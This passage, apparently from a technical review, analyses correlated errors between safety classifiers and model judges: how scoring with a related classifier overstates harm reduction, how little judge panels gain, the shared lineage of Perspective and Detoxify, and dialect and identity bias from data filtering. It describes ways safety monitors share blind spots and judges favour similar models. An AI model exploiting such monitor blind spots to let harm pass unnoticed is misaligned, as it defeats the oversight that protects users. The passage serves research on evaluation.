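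The rate at which two classifiers miss the same items cannot exceed the smaller of their individual miss rates, p₁ and p₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%, where the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can be at most 5%. At that maximum, the correlation between the errors is only about 0.69, because classifiers with different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. A correlation well below 1 can therefore still mean that the worse classifier misses everything the better one misses.

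A developer who trains with one classifier and evaluates with another needs to know what share of the first classifier's misses the second also misses. If both have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation r, that share is p + r(1 − p). With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55%, so an evaluator with an advertised recall of 90% would catch only 45% of the harm that the training classifier missed.

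The correlation also fits into the earlier formula for how much circular evaluation overstates progress. There, a classifier with recall s guided the training, visible harm fell by v and hidden harm by u, and scoring with the same classifier overstated the fall by (1 − s)(v − u). Suppose that a different classifier with the same recall does the scoring. It catches a share s + (1 − s)r of the visible harm but only s(1 − r) of the hidden harm, and the overstatement becomes

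r(1 − s)(v − u).

In the example of 1,000 responses, that is 18 percentage points times r, the correlation between the two classifiers' errors. The result is 0 points for an independent evaluator, 9 points at a correlation of 0.5, and 18 points when the two classifiers make identical errors. The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that training removes visible harm equally whether or not the second classifier would have caught it.

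### What a panel of judges is worth

Some developers go further and let several models vote. If n judges have equally variable errors and a mean correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one judge. Independent judges would bring it down to 1/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Ten judges with a mean correlation of 0.21 are worth 10/2.89, or about 3.5. However many similar judges join the panel, its worth never exceeds 1/r, which is 4.8 in this case.

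In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The task was natural language inference: each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from their majority. The mean error correlation was 0.391, which gives the nine judges 2.18 effective votes.

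Because the judges' errors were not independent, the panel was barely more accurate than its best member. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, their answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

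Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's worth to 1.94. Weighted voting and other ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Two other studies measured larger panels on the same scale. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts into 21 judges that checked product descriptions for online shops. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used panels of 32 judges on four tasks, one of which was labelling comments as toxic or not.

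| Study | Task | Judges | Mean error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Language inference | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li, Yu and Li | Language inference | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Li, Yu and Li | Toxicity of comments | 32 | 0.58 | 1.7 |

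The correlations for Li, Yu and Li come from working backwards through the formula. The last row, the only one on safety labels, has the highest correlation.

For that test, Li, Yu and Li drew 1,000 comments, each with at least 50 human toxicity ratings, from the public collection Civil Comments. They found that about one and a half randomly chosen human votes per comment would estimate the share of people who find it toxic as accurately as the 32 models did.

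The sample probably makes the judges look more alike than they would on clear-cut comments. It was drawn equally from five bands, ranging from comments that few raters called toxic to comments that most did, so many were borderline. If raters split 55 to 45 on a comment and all 32 judges side with the minority, that counts as 32 errors. The panel also differed from the one used for language inference, so the higher correlation may come from the models rather than the task.

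Choosing judges for variety helped a little. Li, Yu and Li built panels of five and seven by starting with the most accurate models and replacing at most two. On all four tasks, this raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and increased a measure of error diversity by 25% to 56%. The added models ranked 15th or lower on individual accuracy and replaced models in the top six. The gains may be smaller on new items, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

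### Where shared errors come from

Even classifiers with nothing in common would make somewhat correlated errors, because some items are harder than others. Suppose two such classifiers each miss 2.5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of all items are hard. Each then misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss 3.25% of items, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall, which gives a correlation of 0.25. Deliberately misspelled text was one group of hard items, and *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) calls such misspellings a major limitation of the toxicity classifiers of the time.

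Kohli tested this explanation by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. Shuffling preserves the effect of difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, but breaks any other link between the judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the correlation. However, an item can be hard for language models without dividing people, and the test does not measure that kind of difficulty.

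Annotation guidelines are another source of shared errors. Software engineers met the same problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the best-known test of this approach, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked from one specification without contacting each other. Most of the programs failed at least occasionally, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few types of mistake caused most of the joint failures.

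One reason for shared errors, according to the theorists Eckhardt and Lee, is that specifications are finite and sometimes ambiguous, so people with similar training misread them in the same way. A labelling guideline works like a specification. If it doesn't cover coded insults, two groups of annotators working separately may both mark them as harmless, and classifiers trained on either set of labels will learn to pass them.

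Classifiers can also learn the same error from shared training data in which every label is correct. Perspective used to give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), Jigsaw traced this to its training data. Most of the training comments that contained such terms really were toxic, so the model learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw corrected this by giving more weight to the harmless examples. Another team training on the same comments without that correction would probably get the same false alarms.

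Gorbett and colleagues normally fitted both simple classifiers in a pair to the same examples. In one small experiment, they refitted each on a separate half of the examples. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of classifier and did not change for the other. Sharing the same examples therefore mattered little. But both halves came from the same datasets with the same labels, so the experiment did not test the effect of a bias that runs through a whole source.

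When a larger model labels a harmful text as safe and a guard model trains on that label, the guard model learns the same error. Qwen3Guard is exposed to this risk because it was trained partly on labels from larger Qwen models.

Such connections can be hard to see from outside. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares several graders, including Perplexity's Decider and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decider is built on a Qwen model, but its published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna, to label artificial examples. The documentation does not give the number of examples, so nobody outside Perplexity can tell how much the Decider learned from Luna's family.

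There is little evidence on how much copied labels raise correlation. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.71 between 13 judges on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and 0.49 on two datasets with human labels. It attributes the difference to judges having learned similar standards. But the datasets also contain different texts, which alone could explain the gap.

Guard models are most closely related when they share a base model, because they start with the same vocabulary and the same gaps in knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard, a shared base architecture raised this rate by 7.6 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy and other factors. In a second dataset, two of Meta's Llama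 models, one of which also reads images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both missed.

### Detoxify, Perspective and Civil Comments

Several of these routes appear in the history of Detoxify, a package of models released by Unitary. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) describes two of the models, an "original" model trained on Wikipedia comments and an "unbiased" model trained on data from Jigsaw. Those data are the Civil Comments collection, which Jigsaw published in 2019 for a competition on unintended bias in toxicity classifiers.

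Perspective's labels come from a similar process. Jigsaw built the service with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and took some of the training comments from the forums of *The New York Times*, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Crowd workers labelled the comments using Jigsaw's published guidelines. A score of 0.6 means that roughly six out of ten raters would call the comment toxic, and the Civil Comments labels also record the share of raters who called a comment toxic. Both classifiers therefore reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

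Perspective and Detoxify agree more closely with each other than with classifiers outside their family. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, found that Perspective gave the same verdict as ToxicBert on 96.1% of texts, but matched another classifier, DSC, on only 78.9%. ToxicBert appears to be the Detoxify model that Unitary distributes under that name. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) found the same pattern in scores for political tweets from the United States. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's Moderation API.

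These figures measure how often the classifiers agree on safety labels, not how often they make the same errors. Two accurate classifiers would also agree on most texts, and most texts are harmless and easy to classify. In the chatbot study, Perspective's recall was only 0.64 against the majority vote of three of the researchers. A classifier can therefore miss about a third of the toxic texts and still agree with a related classifier almost all the time. Researchers would have to compare the two on the toxic texts alone to find out how many of those misses they share.

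Perspective's errors follow patterns that a related classifier could share. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared its scores with the ratings of study participants. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but participants found harmless, 82% contained profanity. Of those it scored low but participants found toxic, 39% were attacks on people's identity, 17% were political attacks and 9% were threats. One threat described piping car exhaust into a closed room but contained no rude words. A model trained on data from the same organisation could well have the same weakness, though the study did not test Detoxify.

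Researchers have nevertheless used Perspective and Detoxify as separate checks. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* had people relabel 100 texts from each of three toxicity datasets, then used Perspective and the two Detoxify models as "external annotators" to validate the labels. If all three agreed with a label, that may have meant only that the label fitted Jigsaw's definition. Testing Detoxify on Civil Comments would have a similar flaw, because it would show how well Detoxify reproduces the kind of labels it learned from.

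### How bias changes with relatedness

The most detailed comparison of degrees of relatedness comes from the *Preference Leakage* experiments, in which Li and colleagues trained "student" models on text written by one language model and had the same or another model judge the results. The tasks were general instructions, not safety. Their score compares two judges, i and j, each with its own student. Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives student i, and

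A(i, j) = ½ [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)]

for the average win rate that the two judges give student i. The preference leakage score is then

½ [ (WR(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ].

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means the judges, on balance, do not favour their own students.

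Li and colleagues varied the link between the model that wrote the training data and the judge, using Mistral students and two sets of test questions:

| Link between the data's author and the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Author had learned from the judge, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Author had learned from the judge, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
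| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the "same series" test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged. The "different series" test used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. A model's brand was therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, and direct descent was a better one. When a student model learned from the judge and then taught a new student, nearly all the bias remained.

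The fall from 8.9% to 2.8% may overstate the effect of distance, because the older judges were also weaker. A judge that distinguishes less well between answers will show less favouritism of any kind. Each row is also based on only one pair of companies.

The training method mattered about as much as the relationship. The 23.6% score came from fine-tuning on text the judge had written. When the student instead learned from the judge's preferences between pairs of responses, the score was 5.2%. A safety classifier that filters data or supplies rewards also selects text without writing any, so 5.2% is the closer parallel.

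The bias also seems to depend largely on style, which matters less to a classifier that looks for harm. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Judges also favour models from their own family that they did not help train. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined panels that compare answers in pairs and found a preference linked to model family in all four families it tested.

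### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing an evaluator from another company removes the obvious ties but leaves much of the correlation in errors. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A smaller panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent judges, which was less than the full panel of nine was worth. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

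Kim and colleagues looked for the causes in much larger samples. Among 71 models answering four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. Having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to this agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. In this dataset, accuracy therefore predicted shared errors better than having the same developer did.

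Some similarities had no known cause. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has published a connection between them. A developer who assumed that models from different companies were independent could have used one of these to evaluate the other.

This measure does not carry over directly to safety labels, because when there are only two labels, two classifiers that both err on an item always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for safety is how often they err on the same items.

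In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that works for both cases. It is the agreement between two models beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would reach, divided by the maximum possible excess, so zero means independence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

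Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made errors similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%. The result is a correlation, since nobody made a model less similar to its judge and measured the effect.

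Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones show the same tendency. Rao and Callison-Burch had three current language models grade essays, dialogues and chatbot answers alongside Jev, a grading model that returns probabilities instead of text. They then collected the 84 errors Jev was most confident about. On these items, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. But some of these errors may reflect doubtful human labels. Among the items Jev got wrong, 72 had been rated by several people, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of them.

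### What pairing across families achieves

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They gave 15 open models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, true and false claims and measured how often two models both accepted a false one (joint error). They read each model's verdict with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the mean error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but joint error was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the other type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but joint error was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

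The joint-error formula explains why. Two of the five families had only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs, so they raised the first term, p₁p₂, for that group. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three families that had several models:

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | Joint error from chance | Joint error from correlation | Total |
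|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

The mass-mean probes had error rates of about 21%, which makes the square root in the formula about 0.17. A fall of 0.07 in the correlation therefore lowers joint error by only 1.2 percentage points, and a slight rise in the chance term cancels part of that. Joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether it crossed families. The one-point reduction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

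Accuracy made a bigger difference. Using probes to read verdicts from the models' activations, instead of taking their text answers, lowered joint error from 13.3% to 9.1%. A drop in the chance term accounted for 3.9 of those 4.2 points, because the probes made fewer mistakes. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the better probe's errors.

Lowering the correlation helps circular evaluation more than these totals suggest, because only the correlation distorts the measured percentage fall. The chance term has no distorting effect, as is also true with an independent evaluator. In the example of 1,000 responses, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the overstatement from 6.5 percentage points to 4.7. A more accurate evaluator with the same correlation would also reduce the overstatement, and would find more of the remaining harm.

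Gorbett and colleagues tested factual claims, reviews and reading questions, not safety labels, so it is unknown whether guard models from different families differ by a similar amount. A developer can measure the difference for a particular pair by running both classifiers on responses that people have labelled harmful and counting how many both miss.

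## What detoxification studies found about filtering training data

When a classifier filters training data, it misses some harmful documents and removes some harmless ones. Scoring the trained model with the same classifier reveals neither error. The misses stay hidden because the classifier also misses the same kind of harmful text in the model's output.

Toxicity scores miss the filter's false alarms because they cover only what the model writes. If the filter discards harmless documents that mention gay people, the model may write about them less often or less well, and the score doesn't measure that loss. The score can even improve, since the classifier would have flagged some of the missing text. Researchers can find this damage only by testing something other than toxicity, such as how well the model predicts harmless text about different groups.

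### Perspective as filter and evaluator

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested a filtered corpus with both Perspective's scores and human ratings. The exact figures are of historical interest because the models had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Perspective is about to close. The survey by Hartmann and colleagues showed that the approach was common at the time.

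Welbl and colleagues, at Google's sister company DeepMind, started from C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. C4's creators had already removed pages containing words from a list of profanities and slurs. The team scored the documents with Perspective, then trained one model on the full corpus and three more on versions without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

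The thresholds were far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that the paper recommends for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, but the strictest filter removed 78%. By Perspective's own scores, then, fewer than 1% of the documents it removed were more likely toxic than not.

Welbl and colleagues chose to reuse Perspective to filter the corpus instead of using a classifier of their own, because Perspective most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation.

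The team wanted to avoid that overlap in output filtering, where the model writes up to four continuations and returns the first that a classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies. They trained a separate classifier based on the language model BERT, but they used Jigsaw's Civil Comments as training data, so it belonged to the same family as Perspective. They also tried PPLM, a steering method that adjusts the model's internal state while it writes, using a toxicity classifier trained on another Jigsaw dataset.

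The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Training data and output filter | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Full corpus, BERT output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Threshold 0.05, BERT output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |

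Stricter data filters mostly gave lower toxicity scores, but the output filter lowered them more than even the strictest data filter. Translation metrics showed a similar difference between choosing finished outputs and choosing training data. The toxicity scores alone don't show how much of the output filter's advantage is real and how much comes from errors that the BERT classifier shares with Perspective.

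### What the human raters found

Some Perspective scores were already at 1% or below, so Welbl and colleagues asked whether further reductions were still meaningful. They had 49 annotators rate 300 continuations from each setting, with at least three people rating each text. Because high-scoring texts had become rare, the team oversampled them and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

Human raters also found that each method reduced average toxicity, and their ratings put the settings in largely the same order as Perspective's scores. This is good evidence that filtering improved the models. About a third of the rated texts came from the lowest quarter of Perspective's range, so the raters had some chance of finding harmful text that Perspective had missed. But there were only about 105 such texts per setting, so a miss rate of 1% would typically have produced a single example.

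The raters also used Perspective's definition of toxicity. They followed Jigsaw's annotation instructions, slightly adapted for text written by a model, and judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. They could therefore catch Perspective misapplying Jigsaw's definition, but could not correct the definition itself. The paper gives false medical information as an example of harm that typical definitions of toxicity leave out. The instructions also did not settle whether sarcasm, quoted abuse or discriminatory political opinions counted as toxic. Agreement between raters was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

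The raters and Perspective disagreed most at the top of the scale. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the filtering became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. Perspective gave 0.90 to tasting notes for a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 to an advertisement for lessons in double bass and bassoon. There is little data for the most extreme setting, since only three texts in that sample still scored 0.75 or more.

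As a model produces fewer harmful responses, a larger share of the flags from any evaluator with a fixed false-alarm rate will be wrong, even if no classifier is reused. When 100 of 1,000 responses were harmful, 62% of the flags from the earlier classifier with 72% recall were correct. If only 10 were harmful and it still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, about 7 of its roughly 57 flags would be correct, or 13%.

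Such false alarms make the improvement look smaller than it was, while shared misses make it look larger. The study does not report separate rates for the two, so it does not show which effect was stronger.

On the unfiltered model's output, Perspective's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.49, and the BERT classifier's was 0.59. When Perspective was used to filter the training data at the strictest setting, its correlation fell to 0.30, while that of the BERT classifier, which had not filtered the data, fell only to 0.54. Perspective's larger drop hints at a problem with using the same classifier to filter and evaluate, since it is what one would expect if a filter removes the harm it can detect.

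The results were different for the output filter, which used the BERT classifier to choose among continuations from the unfiltered model. The BERT classifier's correlation with the raters rose slightly, to 0.62, and Perspective's dropped to 0.35. Reusing a classifier therefore cannot be the only reason the correlations changed. Each correlation is based on about 300 texts, and the texts were sampled using Perspective's scores, which may have affected the two classifiers differently.

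### Identity groups

Many of the remaining flagged continuations contained one of a few words. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's continuations and in 4.1% of those flagged (scored above 0.5). For the model with the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The total number of flagged continuations had fallen, so these percentages do not mean that the filtered model used the words more often. One author checked 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Still, a developer who kept lowering this model's Perspective score would be working largely on a single word, and could make progress simply by having the model avoid it.

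To check whether filtering had made the model worse, Welbl and colleagues measured its loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, averaged over all tokens. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 34% on the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones. Overall, the filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters. But the annotators' ratings for grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt differed by at most four percentage points between the original model and any filtered or steered one.

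Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but raised the loss for female actors more. Among four ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their loss rose most after filtering. Filtering also shrank the corpus, which explains some of the overall increase, but the study did not train a model on an equally small random sample for comparison. The smaller corpus does not readily explain why the increases differed between groups.

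Loss can also understate this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for output filters that let a rejected text through with some small probability ε. The filtered model then gives any document at least ε times its original probability. For a document of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

−(ln ε) / *n*.

If ε is one in 100 million and the document has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18. A filter that rejected every text about actresses would raise the loss on those texts by at most 0.18, even though the model would almost never produce one. The proof does not cover data filters, but the paper advises the same caution there, since a large gap in loss between groups indicates bias but bias can also exist when the gap is small.

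### Dialects

Perspective also scores dialects differently. Welbl and colleagues found that it scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-Aligned English. African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4's documents, and a filter based on Perspective would tend to remove it at a higher rate. After filtering, loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on those in White-Aligned English.

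The team then used tweets in each dialect as prompts and scored the continuations both automatically and with human raters. The automatic figures are the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and the human figures are average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dialect of the prompt | Model | Perspective | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American English | Unfiltered | 72% | 0.11 |
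| African-American English | Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.02 |
| White-Aligned English | Unfiltered | 59% | 0.10 |
| White-Aligned English | Threshold 0.05 | 14% | 0.04 |

According to Perspective, the filtered model was still more than 50% more likely to produce toxic text when the prompt was in African-American English. The raters found no such difference, though their averages, each based on 100 texts, had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 and cannot rule out a small gap in either direction. A developer who relied on Perspective alone could have concluded that the model needed stronger filtering for African-American English, which would have removed even more of the dialect from the corpus.

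Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage with methods that leave the original training corpus unchanged. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, a second steering method called GeDi, and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four methods took their definition of toxicity from Civil Comments.

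The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so higher values mean worse prediction. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. GeDi has an adjustable strength, and at high strength that ratio approached 400.

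Crowd workers compared continuations from each detoxified model with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated the continuations from all four methods less toxic than GPT-2's, in line with the human ratings in the DeepMind study. They also found that text quality dropped more for prompts in African-American English, especially in how well the text stayed on topic.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. Raters who do not know a dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and the names of minority groups are unusually common in toxic examples, a problem Jigsaw also found in Perspective's training data. A language model detoxified using such labels learns to avoid both the dialect and the names.

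The test sets used by Xu and colleagues may have hidden part of the effect. To make sure the test tweets were harmless, they discarded those that Perspective scored as toxic. This probably also removed harmless tweets that Perspective had misjudged, which a model shaped by Jigsaw's labels would likely handle worst.

### Models that recognise less harm

Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data also makes the model worse at recognising such text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and another corpus, the Pile. They then fine-tuned each model on the same examples to detect offensive or hateful text, so any consistent difference between the models had to come from the original corpus.

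The researchers used Perspective to measure how much toxic text the models produced. For C4, they calculated average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered data.

| Filter | Data kept | Ability to recognise toxicity | Production of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the least toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
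| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| List of bad words | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The losses were largest on the hardest examples. On the fourth round of DynaHate, a set of adversarial hate speech examples built up over several rounds, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 with the strictest filter. On Social Bias Frames, an easier test of offensiveness, it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models got better at recognising toxicity when Longpre and colleagues instead filtered C4 for quality and discarded more than half of it.

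The table also contains a possible case of circular evaluation. The word list and Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 removed similar amounts of data and harmed recognition equally. Yet toxic output, as measured by Perspective, fell much more in the model trained on data that Perspective had filtered. Perspective may find toxic documents better than a word list does. It may also give better scores to models trained on data it selected, as translation metrics did from English to Chinese. A second evaluator would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study used only Perspective.

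Welbl and colleagues saw a similar decline in toxicity recognition. PPLM uses a small classifier that reads the language model's internal representations. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the language model was trained on the most heavily filtered corpus.

Suppose a developer filters a corpus with one classifier, trains a language model on the rest and then turns that model into a guard model. The guard model's pretraining data contains little of the kind of text that the first classifier removed, and in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on labelled examples did not fully make up for this. If the developer then uses the guard model both to shape the next language model and to score it, more harm goes undetected. In the earlier example of circular evaluation, lowering the classifier's recall from 80% to 70% would raise the overstatement from 18 percentage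 points to 27.

Neither study built such a guard model or checked whether the filtered models missed the same texts as Perspective. A developer can avoid the problem by building the guard model from a language model trained on unfiltered data. Longpre and colleagues go further and recommend removing the *least* toxic documents when the goal is to detect toxicity.

A newer experiment suggests that filtering can also weaken a model's response to harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had classifiers rate web text from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. All the models then received the same instruction training, which included refusals, followed by fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Finally, the researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

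| Training data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues explain the increase in the second row by saying that a model never shown unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This fits the results on recognition, but the experiment did not test recognition separately. The increase does not contradict the drop in toxic output in the earlier studies, because those studies had models continue a piece of web text, and continuing a text without insults is a different skill from refusing a request for dangerous help.

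The pipeline used one model, GPT-4o-mini, both to label the filter's training data and to judge how often the finished models refused harmless requests. This overlap probably did little damage, because the judge only had to recognise refusals and unhelpful answers, not decide what was harmful.

### Rewriting toxic text instead of removing it

Rewriting avoids discarding whole documents, and Maini and colleagues used it for part of their data. But if a classifier helps choose the rewritten versions, toxic text that the classifier misses can stay in the corpus. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example with Detoxify.

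Shao and colleagues' method prompts a language model to rewrite a hateful text without the toxicity, while making the tokens favoured by a smaller model trained on hateful text less likely. It produces several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score, giving equal weight to a low Detoxify score and to closeness in meaning to the original. They fine-tuned language models on 640 of the rewritten texts and used Detoxify again to score the models' output. They report no human ratings of toxicity.

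For the largest version of GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 42%. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers tested them separately:

- With the rewriting prompt alone, the figure was 48%.
- Suppressing toxic tokens as well brought it to 26%.
- Letting the combined score choose among three versions left it at 28%.

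Most of the improvement came from a step that did not use Detoxify, which is evidence against circularity as the main explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the full method, which reached 18%, chose among 18 versions produced with a wider range of randomness. The extra choice gave Detoxify more influence, and the experiment does not show how much of the last ten points came from it.

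A filter of this kind can leave prejudice behind, as one of the rewritten texts printed in the paper illustrates. The text contains no slurs, but its narrator describes feeling uneasy whenever a black man enters the narrator's bookshop. The paper does not give the text's Detoxify score. A model that learns from such examples could express the same prejudice in polite words, and a classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary would have trouble detecting it.

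### Four judges for an image generator

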